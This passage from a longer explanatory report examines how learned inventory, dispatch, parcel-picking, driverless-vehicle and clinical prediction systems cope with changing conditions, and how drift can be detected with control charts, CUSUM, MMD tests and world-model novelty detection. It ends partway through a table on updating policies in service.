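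Road closures are a particular problem for driverless trucks that run on fixed routes. A taxi can usually take another street, but a truck may have no approved alternative for a hundred miles. When California barred Waymo from motorways, its taxis kept working on city streets. The same order would shut down a driverless truck service between cities, so the truck operator would have a stronger financial reason to resist such a restriction.

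California's regulator may soon face that decision. *Driverless cars can now get citations* (ABC7 News, 2026) reports that new rules will let companies test heavy driverless trucks on the state's roads and let local officials electronically close areas to automated vehicles during emergencies. A truck would receive an electronic closure before its sensors could detect the blocked road, if an official had learned of the emergency and drawn the boundary in time.

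## What happens to learned stock, dispatch and parcel-handling policies when conditions shift?

Learned policies in live service now decide how much of each product to order, which vehicle takes which job, and how robot arms sort parcels. The dispatch systems described here assign taxis to passengers, not trucks to loads.

Stock orders go wrong when demand jumps, a supplier delivers late, a port closes or a government imposes a tariff. A dispatcher has to handle demand that moves to another part of the city because of a storm or a concert, and a robot arm has to handle new packaging when a seller switches to it. In a Markov decision process, a closed port changes the transition function P because the same order now arrives later, while a tariff changes the reward R because each unit costs more.

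### A stock level that stops working

Suppose weekly demand for a product follows a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and a shop wants a 90 per cent chance of meeting all of it. If a missed sale costs *b* and a leftover unit costs *h*, the best target is b/(b + h), so 90 per cent is right when a missed sale costs nine times as much as a leftover. The shop needs

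100 + 1.28 × 20 ≈ 126 units.

If mean weekly demand rises to 150 units and the spread stays the same, the chance that 126 units are enough falls to about 11 per cent. The shop sells about 125 units in an average week, so customers go without roughly 25 of the 150 they want.

Those sales figures also understate the change. A model that treated sales as demand would estimate a 25 per cent rise in demand, when the true rise was 50 per cent. If the shop then stocked 151 units, it would still run out about half the time.

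Delivery times make the problem worse. As *Non-Stationary Inventory Control with Lead Times* (2026) points out, today's stock was ordered under past demand. With a three-week delivery time, a shop that recognised the jump at once would still have three weeks of shortages. If it ordered enough to keep 176 units in stock and demand had returned to 100 by the time the order arrived, about 76 would be left over.

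### Training on replayed demand at Amazon

In *Deep Inventory Management*, Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to place Amazon's orders directly. The network takes in a product's past demand, price, cost, current stock and orders on the way, and outputs the quantity to buy.

They trained it by replaying history. The retailer's order does not change how many customers wanted the product that week, so a computer can take the recorded demand, try a different order and work out the resulting stock and profit by arithmetic. The designers of learned sepsis treatments had no such shortcut, because a different dose would have changed the patient. The reward for each week is

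price × min(demand, stock) − cost × units ordered.

Because the simulator's arithmetic is differentiable, training can calculate how a small change in each of the network's parameters would alter the total reward.

Madeka and colleagues first correct the records for lost sales, using visits to the product's web page. If 1,000 visits while the product was in stock led to 100 purchases, another 500 visits after it sold out would add an estimated 50 purchases, for a corrected demand of 150.

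They also prove a limit on how misleading a replay can be. Suppose it compares M policies on N products over T weeks, with each weekly reward between R_min and R_max. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated average return of every policy is within

(R_max − R_min) × T × √(ln(2M/δ) / 2N)

of the true one. Four times as many products halve the error. But the proof assumes that the products are independent, and a pandemic changes demand for thousands of them in the same weeks. For learning about pandemics, a dataset of 80,000 products that covers one pandemic is closer to a single example than to 80,000. The dataset that Madeka and colleagues used ran from April 2017 to August 2019 and covered none.

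On the last 19 weeks of these data, the policy earned 79 per cent of what an ordering rule with perfect foresight would have earned. The best of the simple rules earned 74 per cent, and a standard engineered rule earned 65 per cent.

The live test was a randomised trial of 10,000 products over 26 weeks. The learned policy set the orders for one group, and Amazon's existing engineered rule set them for the other. The learned policy cut stock by about 12 per cent, give or take 6, with no significant difference in revenue. This is good evidence that it did better on average, but Madeka and colleagues do not say when the trial took place or report results separately for any shock. Any shock would have affected both groups, and the average result would not show how either rule coped with it.

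### Late and incomplete deliveries

The first Amazon policy was trained in a simulator where every order arrived in one complete shipment. Real suppliers often send only part of an order or split it over several weeks. *Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics* (Andaz, Eisenach and colleagues, 2023) added a second neural network that predicts how much of an order will arrive in each of the following weeks.

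In the simulation, a policy trained with realistic deliveries earned 17.8 per cent more than an engineered rule, while one trained with complete deliveries earned 9.6 per cent more than the rule. The simulator also used the realistic deliveries, which gave the first policy an advantage, but the gap still shows that training under the wrong supply conditions can reduce earnings.

Two randomised live trials followed, each covering thousands of products for several months. The new policy raised the reward by 3.5 per cent in the first trial and 2.7 per cent in the second, and sales by 3.4 and 1.8 per cent. It also held 11.1 and 3.3 per cent more stock than the existing rule. The earlier policy's gains had come from holding less stock, so "better inventory control" meant different things in the two projects.

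The delivery model was trained and tested on data that included ordinary supplier problems but ended on 1 February 2020, shortly before the pandemic disrupted American supply chains. A month-long port closure could produce a pattern of arrivals found nowhere in those data. A later paper by some of the same researchers, *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (2025), builds known properties of good ordering rules into the network and reports results on standard test problems, including ones with perishable goods and products with two suppliers.

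### One policy for a million stock decisions

Alibaba has gone further in deploying learned policies. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned policy that by October 2025 controlled replenishment for all the stock Alibaba manages on Tmall, its online shopping platform. The policy covers more than 100,000 products in about 20 main warehouses, or over a million combinations of product and warehouse.

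The policy combines a neural network with a classical ordering rule:

order = max(target − stock on hand and on the way, 0)

The target is a weighted sum of recent demand, longer-term demand, a short-term forecast and a long-term forecast, plus a constant. The network sets the weights for each product from 190 inputs, including the season, the delivery time and upcoming promotions.

This structure lets the target adjust to changes in demand without any change to the network's parameters. If all four demand figures rise by half and the weights stay the same, the target rises by about half as well. This robustness depends on accurate demand figures and on the old weights still suiting the new conditions.

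Alibaba also aims to retrain the policy about every six weeks on the latest 90 days of data. If demand jumps the day after a retraining, about half of the data for the next one will still come from before the jump. One training run takes about 24 hours, and the tests in the paper used ten runs in a row. In the first weeks of a shock, the policy therefore has to adjust mainly through its daily inputs. The 90-day window also drops rare events. For example, the latest data for a version trained in late October doesn't include November's Singles' Day sale, one of the largest shopping events in the world.

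Xie and colleagues report three live results:

- In July 2024, Alibaba tried the policy on 10 per cent of its imported products. Compared with the other 90 per cent, the share of days ending out of stock fell by 0.83 per cent and the average time a unit spent in the warehouse fell by 9.5 days. Alibaba had picked products with serious stock problems, and such products often improve by themselves, so the gain is probably too flattering.
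- In April 2025, Alibaba extended the policy to all imported and 87 per cent of domestic products. It then simulated what the old policies would have done that month. The new one cut storage time by one day for imports and two for domestic goods, with no detectable change in stockouts.
- In July and August 2025, storage time for imports was 20 per cent lower than a year earlier. This period included retraining, so it suggests that new versions did not upset the system.

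*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the deployment as an improvement on an existing method that was already tuned. That is fair for imports, but Xie and colleagues say the old method for domestic goods was cruder, which partly explains the larger gain there.

None of these results shows how a policy performs under a shock. Xie and colleagues chose July and August because they are relatively calm and have no major promotions. They also warn that a policy trained on fixed delivery times may run short of stock if real delivery times vary a lot, as they would during a port closure.

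### How did such systems fare in the pandemic?

The evidence from the pandemic is thinner and mostly comes from the companies themselves. *DriftGuard* (2026), a paper on supply-chain forecasting, says that a major grocery chain's forecasts for toilet paper in early 2020 were wrong by orders of magnitude. It doesn't name the chain, so nobody can check the story or find out what the chain did next.

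Alibaba's forecasts also got worse, according to Digital Strategy Consulting's *Alibaba strengthened its AI to learn new pandemic shopping patterns* (2021). The company's engineers, rather than the system itself, reworked the short-term forecasting to include the previous week's sales before big promotions and outside data such as COVID-19 case numbers.

Chicago Booth's *When Retail Buyers Panic, A.I. Keeps Calm* reports a study in which Alibaba's learned ordering system outperformed human buyers during deep disruption, in part because people tend to overreact to risk. Three of the four researchers worked for Alibaba. According to Xie and colleagues, this earlier system mainly dealt with suppliers who could not deliver full orders during pandemic shortages, and it needed a separate model for each group of similar products.

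These accounts are compatible because a system can do much worse than it did before a crisis and still do better than a frightened buyer. For a company choosing between the two, the comparison with the buyer is the useful one, but it doesn't measure how much worse a learned policy performs when conditions change.

In *How peak events like Prime Day helped Amazon navigate the pandemic*, Amazon describes the pandemic as an unplanned peak that lasted more than two years. It says its existing tools played an essential role, but that it also had to examine how to adapt them. This is a fair description of a mixed result, but it includes no figures to show how well the tools worked.

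### When recent demand is a bad guide

Any policy that follows recent demand closely can overreact, as people do. If households buy two months' supply of toilet paper in one week, the policy will order more, and demand may then fall below normal just as the larger orders arrive.

*Distributionally Robust Dynamic Inventory Control* (2026) tests this trade-off in simulation by fitting several ordering policies to past demand and holding them fixed while the pattern of demand changes. One policy relies on recent demand but guards against a range of possible outcomes. When recent demand helped predict later demand, this policy cost 872.9, compared with 896.2 for a rule with a fixed stock target. When each period's demand was independent of the last, the fixed-target rule cost less, at 858.6 compared with 869.8.

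The flexible policy went from 2.6 per cent cheaper than the fixed one to 1.3 per cent more expensive. A manager who knows that demand has changed still has to judge whether the latest sales are a reliable guide to the next ones. Retraining more often doesn't remove the need for that judgement, because a model retrained during a panic learns from sales that may not predict later ones.

### What a tariff does to the right order

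A tariff can change the best order quantity even if demand stays the same. Suppose the shop in the first example buys a unit for $10, sells it for $19 and loses $1 on each one left over. Its best target is 9/(9 + 1), or 90 per cent. If a tariff adds $5 to the cost and competition keeps the price at $19, the profit on each sale falls to $4 and the best target falls to 4/(4 + 1), or 80 per cent. The shop should now stock about 117 units instead of 126.

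Amazon's learned policy receives each product's price and cost, so it could respond to the higher cost if its training data included similar margins. Advance notice is harder for it to use. A human buyer who hears that a tariff will start next month can order early. Madeka and colleagues list the time until public holidays among the policy's inputs, but not the time until a tariff starts.

Live deployments offer only weak evidence of how these policies cope with changing conditions. Alibaba rolled out its policy in April 2025, when the United States and China raised tariffs on each other's goods above 100 per cent. Xie and colleagues do not mention tariffs, and their averages cover the whole month, so their results can't show how well the policy handled the affected products. The Amazon trials can't show this either, because their results appeared before the tariffs of 2025 and 2026.

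### A dispatcher that learns every ten seconds

Most of the learned systems in hospitals, trucks and warehouses do not change between updates, but the ride-hailing company DiDi has deployed a system that changes its policy while in use. *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (2022) describes the system, which runs at full scale in one major city after successful live trials against the previous method.

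Every two seconds, the software scores the possible pairs of drivers and passengers and picks the set of pairs with the highest total. The score must account for more than the current fare, because where a trip ends affects how far away the driver's next passenger is. A learned value function estimates how much a driver can expect to earn from each place and time. The system updates this function every ten seconds using the latest assignments.

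A simplified update shows how fast this can be:

new value = old value + α × (latest result − old value)

If α is 0.1, each update removes a tenth of the gap between the old value and the new conditions, so about 90 per cent of the gap is gone after 22 updates. When a concert ends and passengers crowd into one district, updating that district's value every ten seconds would close that much of the gap in under four minutes. A system that adapts this fast also follows false signals quickly, so choosing α involves the same trade-off as choosing between fixed and flexible stock rules.

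Lyft built a similar system. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (2023) says that the system clearly improved on a method the company had refined for years, and that such uses are still rare because many people find it hard to trust an algorithm that can update itself. *GenMatch* (2026) instead uses a model that generates the assignments directly, and reports significant gains over the production system in every city where it ran a live test. Its training data has a gap like the one in sales records, because a pair that the system never offered to a driver has no recorded outcome.

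These trials compare dispatchers under ordinary variation in city traffic and don't isolate the effect of a shock. Their results also apply only partly to freight. A 20-minute taxi trip produces a result 45 times as fast as a 15-hour truck journey, and there are far fewer truck journeys than taxi rides to learn from. A freight dispatcher that updated its values the same way would need days or weeks to learn what DiDi's can learn in minutes.

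### How a robot arm chooses a parcel

At Amazon's sorting sites, robot arms called Robin pick parcels from a pile on a conveyor belt and place them on small mobile robots. Each arm grips with up to eight suction cups. *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) describes how the arm decides which parcel to take and where to grip it.

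A neural network separates the parcels in the camera image and labels their material. The software then calculates features of each possible pick, such as how flat the surface is, how tall the parcel is, how many suction cups would touch it and how well they would line up with it. A learned model made of decision trees uses these features to estimate the probability that each pick will succeed. The arm tries the highest-ranked pick it can reach without a collision.

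In a live trial with about 1.16 million picks per method, the learned ranking succeeded 93.7 per cent of the time and the best hand-written ranking 92.3 per cent. In production, 98 per cent of more than 200 million picks succeeded. At the fleet's peak of 5 million parcels a day, that rate would mean about 100,000 failures a day. *Pick Planning Strategies for Large-Scale Package Manipulation* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023), a later abstract, gives the peak as 6 million.

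After a failed pick, the system looks at the pile again and chooses again. Unlike the language-model agents that typed commands at a terminal, it keeps no record of the failure, so it may choose the same pick if the parcel has hardly moved. If it finds no feasible pick, the conveyor brings the next pile.

Li and colleagues did not test new packaging, but their model's features should carry over to a new box with flat, firm sides. A paper mailer that leaks air would be harder, because it could look as flat as a plastic one but still slip off the suction cups. The model also has no measurement of how weight is distributed inside a parcel, or of wear in the cups, which caused a sizeable share of its errors, and retraining cannot repair worn cups.

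### Does newer data help?

Li and colleagues conclude that retraining on more recent data improves the model, but their evidence is mixed. On picks near the centre of a parcel, newer data raised the AUROC from 0.725 to 0.755. On picks at random positions, the older model scored 0.807 and the newer one 0.802. The newer dataset was also larger (395,000 picks compared with 230,000), so even the gain on picks near the centre may come from the amount of data rather than its age.

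Adding variety to the data helped more. When the researchers replaced about a tenth of the newer picks with picks at random positions, the AUROC on random picks rose from 0.802 to 0.848, and the score on central picks did not fall. Collecting such data means making some picks that look worse than usual. With the hand-written ranking, choosing positions at random lowered the success rate from 92.3 to 90.6 per cent, but Amazon can accept a few more dropped parcels to get the data.

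### Why frequent retraining is easier here

| Decision | When the result is known | Usual cost of a mistake | How the policy changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering stock at Alibaba | Days to weeks | Lost sales or unsold goods | Retraining about every six weeks |
| Assigning taxis at DiDi | Minutes | A longer wait or a poorer trip | Updates every ten seconds |
| Picking parcels at Amazon | Seconds | A dropped parcel | Retraining offline on past picks |
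| Driving a truck on a motorway | At once for a crash, but crashes are rare | Possibly several deaths | New releases after testing |

The value of quick, plentiful feedback is clearest in parcel handling. Suppose a new mailer makes up 5 per cent of parcels and the arms pick it successfully only 80 per cent of the time. The fleet's failure rate would rise from 2 to 2.9 per cent, adding about 45,000 failures a day. But the arms would also try to pick 250,000 of the new mailers a day and record whether each attempt worked. In two days they would collect more examples of the new mailer than there were picks in the original training set.

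A company can also try a new ordering policy on a random tenth of its products, or a new picking policy on a random tenth of its robot arms, compare the results with the rest, and switch back if they are worse. The same experiment with trucks would take far longer, and a worse policy would put people on the road at risk.

Mistakes do little harm here as much because of the goods as because of the method. If a distributor's policy leaves a shop without toys for a week, the shop loses some sales. A similar shortage of insulin at a hospital would endanger patients, so the distributor would need reserves and human checks that a toy seller can do without.

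## Can a system in use tell that its surroundings have changed?

A hospital that monitors a frozen risk model can check whether this month's patients differ from those in the training data, or whether the predictions have become less accurate. Both checks require data from many patients. A controller that is about to act needs a check on whether the current case resembles anything in its training data. The three checks often give different results, so an alarm is hard to interpret unless staff know which check raised it.

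### A harmless shift and a hidden failure

Suppose a model sorts 1,000 ward patients into two groups and predicts that 2 per cent of the low-risk group and 20 per cent of the high-risk group will die.

| Situation | Low-risk patients | High-risk patients | Predicted deaths | Actual deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 800 | 200 | 16 + 40 = 56 | 16 + 40 = 56 |
| More high-risk patients | 500 | 500 | 10 + 100 = 110 | 10 + 100 = 110 |
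| Same patients, new risks | 800 | 200 | 16 + 40 = 56 | 36 + 20 = 56 |

When the high-risk group grows to 500, any reasonable test on the inputs will raise an alarm, although every prediction is still right. The ward may have to treat far more people, but the model needs no repair. In *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, written on behalf of an expert group at the UK medicines regulator, Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026) likewise point out that a shift in inputs can leave a model's ranking intact and still change how many patients cross the threshold for treatment.

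In the last row, a new treatment has halved the risk in the high-risk group, while a resistant infection has raised the risk in the low-risk group to 4.5 per cent. The inputs and the total number of deaths look the same as before. The model predicts 16 deaths in the low-risk group, but 36 people die. The hospital can discover this error only by comparing predictions with outcomes in each group separately.

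### Why a fall in accuracy takes so long to notice

A hospital can't score a prediction of death within 14 days until the 14 days have passed, and the records may take weeks longer to arrive. Nurses' responses to the model's warnings also distort those records. Rotalinti and colleagues write that in sepsis, early treatment prompted by a model can change patients' physiology, the tests doctors order and the link between readings and recorded outcomes, all at the same time. They say nobody can yet reliably work out how much each change contributes to a drop in performance, and they list detecting change when outcomes are sparse or late as an unsolved research problem.

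Tests before launch don't reliably show how long a model will stay effective. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes a study that followed four models for two and a half years. The models could remain effective for more than a year after training, with a gradual decline. Cross-validation, which tests a model on held-out parts of the original data, was a poor predictor of their long-term reliability.

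Davis, Embí and Matheny (2024) report in *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools* that hospitals have mostly waited for staff to complain. Complaints can reveal problems that no accuracy measure covers, such as an alert that arrives at the wrong point in a nurse's work. But patients may already have been harmed by then, and staff who have lost trust in a model are slow to regain it. Davis, Embí and Matheny would keep complaints as a last resort and have a team track planned software updates and new coding standards, so that it can adjust the affected models beforehand. Tracking announcements requires no detection method, but it works only for changes that somebody announces.

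### A control chart for calibration

A control chart plots a measurement over time between limits that ordinary variation should rarely cross. For a risk model, a suitable measurement is the gap between the number of deaths, O, and the sum of the predicted risks, E. If the predictions are right, this gap has a standard deviation of

SD = √(Σ p(1 − p)),

where p is each patient's predicted risk and the sum runs over the month's patients. For 1,000 patients with a predicted risk of 10 per cent each, E is 100 and the standard deviation is about 9.5. With limits three standard deviations either side, the chart raises an alarm if fewer than 72 or more than 128 patients die.

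If the true risk of death rises to 12 per cent, about 120 patients die each month, which is within the chart's limits. The chart then has roughly a one in five chance of an alarm each month, so the first alarm comes after about five months on average. If the risk rises only to 11 per cent, the average wait is about two and a half years.

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, finds small changes sooner because it adds up the excess from month to month:

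new S = max(0, old S + (O − E)/SD − k)

Random ups and downs mostly cancel out, while a small but persistent excess accumulates. With k = 0.5 and an alarm when S exceeds 5, the rise to 11 per cent takes about ten months to detect, which is still a long time for a ward to use a model that underestimates the risk of death.

Neither chart would flag the last row of the table, where total deaths match the prediction. *Detection of Calibration Drift in Clinical Prediction Models to Inform Model Updating* (Davis, Greevy and colleagues, 2020) therefore tracks a whole calibration curve, which compares predicted with actual risk at every level. The method adjusts the curve as each new patient's result arrives and monitors its error over a variable-length window of recent patients. Such windows generally grow while the error is steady. When the error in the newer part of the window differs from that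 in the older part by more than chance would explain, the method raises an alarm and discards the older part.

*Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes a trade-off in choosing a window of recent COVID-19 patients. A short window can follow a fast change but may contain too few patients for a reliable estimate, and a long one lags behind. The paper uses the latest 2,000 patients, but a window of variable length eases the trade-off.

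Charting the AUROC instead would often miss the problem. In a simulation from *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*, the event rate gradually rose or fell. The C-index, a measure of discrimination similar to the AUROC, averaged 0.81 at the end whether or not the researchers had updated the model. But the calibration intercept of the model they had not updated moved further from its target of zero at every check. The same thing can happen when care improves. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* cites EuroSCORE, a risk score for heart surgery that soon became outdated because patients' outcomes improved quickly.

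### Comparing patients without waiting for outcomes

A system's inputs are available immediately, so a hospital can compare new patients with earlier ones on the day they arrive. A two-sample test estimates how often two groups would differ this much by chance if they came from the same population. Comparing averages is not enough, because a ward's average age may stay the same when equal numbers of young and old patients replace middle-aged ones.

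Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole distributions through the similarity of pairs of patients. A common measure of similarity is

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²),

which is 1 for identical patients and close to 0 for very different ones. The constant σ determines how quickly it falls. Then

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y),

where x and x′ are two old patients and y and y′ are two new ones. If both groups come from the same population, patients are as similar across groups as within them, and the result is close to zero. If the average similarity is 0.8 within each group but 0.6 across them, MMD² is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1.2 = 0.4.

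To test whether the 0.4 could be due to chance, a computer can shuffle the patients between the two groups 1,000 times and recalculate the result each time. If about ten shuffles give a value at least that large, the p-value is about 0.01.

### Seven hospitals in Toronto

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, studied this question using the records of 143,049 patients on general medical wards at seven Toronto hospitals between January 2010 and August 2020. Their neural network estimated each patient's risk of dying in hospital within two weeks and updated the estimate every 24 hours. Its 91 inputs came from laboratory tests, transfusions, imaging reports and administrative data. The team trained the model on records up to 2018 and simulated its use on records from 2019 and 2020, so no doctor acted on its estimates.

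The researchers first tested several detectors on artificial changes, such as added noise and swapped inputs. The best one ran old and new patients through a model trained on the old ones and used MMD to compare the predicted risks, rather than comparing the 91 inputs directly. This method needs no record of who died, and it doesn't react to input changes that don't affect the predictions. However, it can't detect a change in what happens to patients whose readings look the same, which is the hidden failure in the table of 1,000 patients.

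| Comparison | Did the detector find a shift? |
|---|---|
| Men and women | No |
| Age groups under 65 | Yes, and more in younger groups |
| Patients from nursing homes or other acute-care institutions | Yes |
| Model trained at community hospitals, used at academic ones | Yes |
| Model trained at academic hospitals, used at community ones | No |
| Upgrade to a high-sensitivity troponin test at two hospitals | No |
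| Changes in the number of BNP and D-dimer tests at one hospital | Yes |
| COVID-19 pandemic as a whole | No |
| COVID-19 pandemic in 14-day windows | Yes, in April 2020 |

Troponin is a marker of heart damage, and BNP and D-dimer help doctors diagnose heart failure and blood clots. Despite the common worry about new assays, the troponin upgrade caused no detectable shift, while a change in how often doctors ordered two existing tests did. After the BNP and D-dimer changes, the AUROC for patients with respiratory diseases fell by 0.12. The BNP change also came with a fall of 0.26 for diseases of the nervous system, and the D-dimer change with a fall of 0.16 for digestive diseases. These are large losses, although some of the groups are probably small. (The paper gives inconsistent dates for the two changes.)

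In the pandemic result, detection depended on the time window. Pooling the pandemic months averaged out the first wave, but a 14-day window that moved forward one day at a time revealed it.

Subasri and colleagues also tested two ways to repair the model. One was transfer learning, in which developers train a model on data from several hospitals and then briefly on data from the hospital where they will use it. Training on all seven hospitals raised the AUROC by an average of 0.04 at both academic and community hospitals. Community hospitals gained 0.05 when the initial training used only community data, but the results vary too much for that difference to mean anything. More data sometimes made the model worse. Its performance at academic hospitals fell as the team used more community data in the final stage of training, and one hospital got its best model when the team left out one other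 hospital's data.

Drift-triggered updating retrains a model when a detector finds that the data have changed. The preferred version tested 1,000 patient encounters at a time and required a p-value below 0.01 to trigger retraining. It did better than retraining at fixed intervals and, during the pandemic, better than a frozen model. However, training for too long at each update led to catastrophic forgetting.

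Subasri and colleagues report that the updated model's AUROC was 0.44 higher than the frozen model's, a gain that is hard to believe. Since the AUROC can't exceed 1, the frozen model would have scored 0.56 at most, barely better than chance. If the updated model had scored 0.87, the original model's best result for any large group of diseases, the frozen one would have scored 0.43, which is worse than chance. The figure may be a misprint. The researchers also seem to have chosen the threshold and the amount of data using results from the same months on which they measured the gain, which would inflate it. An improvement is plausible, but its size needs confirmation at other hospitals and in live use.

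Even with this approach, retraining has to wait for outcomes, although the detector doesn't need them. The team used the previous 60 days of data for retraining to allow for reporting delays. If an alarm came in the first week of a pandemic, the hospital would not yet have enough outcomes to learn from.

### Do shifts in the data give early warning?

Monitoring a model's inputs would be most useful if the inputs changed before performance fell. In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) looked for a connection between input changes and performance in MIMIC-IV, a public database from a Boston hospital. They used 239,246 admissions from 2008 to 2019, 2.9 per cent of which ended in death.

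Researchers measured how much the data differed between each pair of years and plotted the years as points, with similar years close together. They also trained models on each year's data to predict death in hospital, tested every model on all 12 years, and made a second plot of the years based on the models' scores. In both plots, the years split into an early and a late group at around 2014. The match was statistically significant for every performance measure with one type of model, and for all but one with the other type under one of the two grouping methods.

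The main cause was the switch between two versions of the international diagnosis codes, ICD-9 and ICD-10. Models trained on data from before the switch did worse on patients from after it, and models trained on data from after it did worse on earlier patients, even though the researchers had merged the codes into broad categories to make them comparable. The death rate was stable throughout, so a hospital that monitored only the death rate would not have detected the change.

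The evidence for early warning is much weaker than the evidence for an association. There are only 12 yearly points, and the database disguises dates, so the year assigned to an admission can be off by one in either direction. These data are too coarse to measure a lead time of weeks or months. Hospitals also usually assign diagnosis codes at discharge, so these inputs are available no earlier than the survival outcome.

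The significance test adds little, because any two quantities that drift steadily over 12 years will each split into six early and six late years, and the test would give the same p-value of 0.002 even if they were unrelated. Fernández-Narro and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they repeated the analysis with the original three-year groups, which addresses the uncertain dates but not this problem. Their result supports checking a model whenever the coding system changes, but a hospital would already know the date of that change.

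### The gap between prediction and observation

Tests on groups of patients don't help a controller that must decide within seconds. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues, 2025) uses a world model, which learns to predict a controller's next observation from its past observations and actions. If the world changes, these predictions should diverge from what the controller observes.

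Their main world model, DreamerV2, converts each image x into a compact description z. It can estimate z from the history h alone or from the history and the image together. In a familiar world, the two estimates nearly agree. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the disagreement:

KL[p ‖ q] = Σ p(z) ln(p(z)/q(z))

This is zero when p and q are identical and can never be negative. An engineer could set off an alarm whenever it exceeds a fixed threshold, but choosing the threshold requires some idea of the changes to come. Zollicoffer and colleagues instead calculate a limit from the world model at each step. Conditions count as normal as long as

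KL[p(z|h,x) ‖ p(z|h)] ≤ KL[p(z|h,x) ‖ p(z|h₀)] − KL[p(z|h,x) ‖ p(z|h₀,x)],

where h₀ is a blank history. The left side is the error of a prediction from history alone. On the right, the first term is the error of a blind guess, with neither history nor image, and the second is the error when the model has only the image. The right side therefore measures how much the image helps by itself.

With invented numbers, the error might be 0.5 from history, 6 for a blind guess and 2 from the image. Since 0.5 is less than 6 − 2 = 4, the alarm stays off. Then lava appears where the floor used to be. The history is now misleading, so the error from history rises to 5. The image is unfamiliar, so the error from the image rises to 4. Since 5 is more than 6 − 4 = 2, the alarm goes off.

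The researchers trained policies in grid worlds, Atari games and simulated robot environments, then changed each environment and ran the frozen policy in it for 300 episodes. They compared their method with RIQN, an earlier detector that combines several prediction models with a CUSUM and needs an engineer to tune its thresholds. The table lists the average number of steps before detection and, in brackets, the AUROC for telling changed conditions from normal ones.

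| Change | World-model method | RIQN |
|---|---|---|
| Cars become invisible (Atari) | 0.01 or less (0.99 or more) | 2.9 (0.94) |
| Boxer can use only one arm (Atari) | 53 (0.71) | 348 (0.51) |
| Lava appears (grid world) | 0.1 (0.73) | 0.01 or less (0.76) |
| Higher friction for a walking robot | 5.9 (0.99 or more) | 14 (0.72) |
| Higher joint damping for a four-legged robot | 113 (0.51) | 103 (0.49) |

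When the environment had not changed, the new method's false-alarm rate was 1 per cent or less in every test, while RIQN's averaged 31 per cent in the Atari games and 28 per cent with the robots. RIQN sometimes detected a change sooner, but a detector that raises so many false alarms can seem quick just because it happens to go off soon after a change.

The failure with the four-legged robot is the most relevant to pumps and trucks. With more damping, a joint responds differently to the same command, but the robot looks the same, and both detectors did about as well as guessing. A double-strength drug bag may likewise look like an ordinary one. Such changes are not always hidden, since higher friction altered the walking robot's movements enough for almost perfect detection.

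A detector can flag an observation because it was missing from the training data, even if the world has not changed. In one grid world, the researchers disabled the goal, but their detector often reacted to the back of a door, which the controller's training had never required it to look at. The detector's accuracy was 49 per cent, and it rose to 91 per cent after they trained the controller from both sides of the door. A hospital's detector could similarly flag a patient whose rare disease was missing from the training data, which would be a good reason for caution with the patient but not for retraining the model.

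The method also needs a good world model, since a poor one makes large errors even when nothing has changed. *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (2025) concludes that novelty detection helps planning with world models too, but leaves the effect of the world model's quality for later work.

### Twenty signals on one ward

A hospital might monitor laboratory values, patients' ages, predicted risks, and the missing and late inputs that accompanied the decline of Kopanitsa's four systems. Suppose it tracks 20 independent signals, each with a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm per day. On a day when nothing is wrong, the chance of at least one alarm is

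1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18 per cent,

or about 66 days a year. If two harmful changes happen each year and the system catches both on the day they begin, only two of about 68 alarms are real. Staff who investigate dozens of alarms for nothing will probably stop looking.

Cutting each signal's false-alarm rate to 0.05 per cent reduces the combined rate to about 1 per cent a day, or roughly four false alarms a year, but each signal then has to change more before it triggers an alarm. Repeating a single test many times also produces false alarms. The Toronto simulation covered 550 days, so a daily test with a threshold of 0.01 would produce false alarms on five or six of them even if the patients never changed.

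A controller checks much more often. If each check had a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, a pump that checked every five minutes would average almost three false alarms a day. A truck that checked ten times a second would average one every ten seconds, which is too often for it to pull over each time.

A real change can also be too small to matter. With enough patients, almost any difference becomes statistically significant, and Davis, Embí and Matheny warn that alarms based on significance may trigger updates with no clinical value. Rotalinti and colleagues recommend tying alarm thresholds to clinical concern, such as the number of patients whose care would change, with a higher threshold for action than for a warning. Wasting an hour of an analyst's time on a false alarm is tolerable, but automatically retraining the model may do damage. In the simulation of survival models, when the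 event rate stayed constant, updating the model moved calibration further from its targets than not updating it.

### How a vehicle might recognise its limits

Companies have disclosed little about how their vehicles detect that they are leaving their operational design domain. Weather alerts can come too late, as Waymo found in Atlanta, and fault monitors like Waabi's cover failures of the truck better than changes in the road. A vehicle must also respond correctly to what it detects, and the San Antonio car drove into a flood it had detected.

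A truck could measure some conditions itself. If its stored map places a road sign 250 metres ahead and the lidar first detects the sign at 150 metres, fog or rain has probably cut the sensor's range, and the truck can slow down to match. Disagreement between several copies of a driving model is another possible signal, and in the CARLA simulations it gave some warning four seconds before a crash. At 29 m/s, a truck covers 116 metres in four seconds but needs 169 metres to stop on a dry road, so a warning that late could reduce the speed of a collision but might not prevent it.

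Comparing prediction with observation works less well for detecting a loss of grip. If ice limits a truck's deceleration to 1 m/s², a gentle brake command for 0.5 m/s² slows the truck exactly as the software predicts for a dry road. The predicted and observed deceleration differ only when the truck tries to brake harder than the ice allows.

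## Can a policy be updated in service, and who must approve it?

A hospital that has traced an alarm to a real change can adjust one threshold, replace the whole model, or do something in between. Small changes need little data and leave most of the earlier tests valid, but they fix only some faults. The delays in the table are rough estimates because they depend on how quickly outcomes arrive.

| Change | Data needed | Delay | Main risk |
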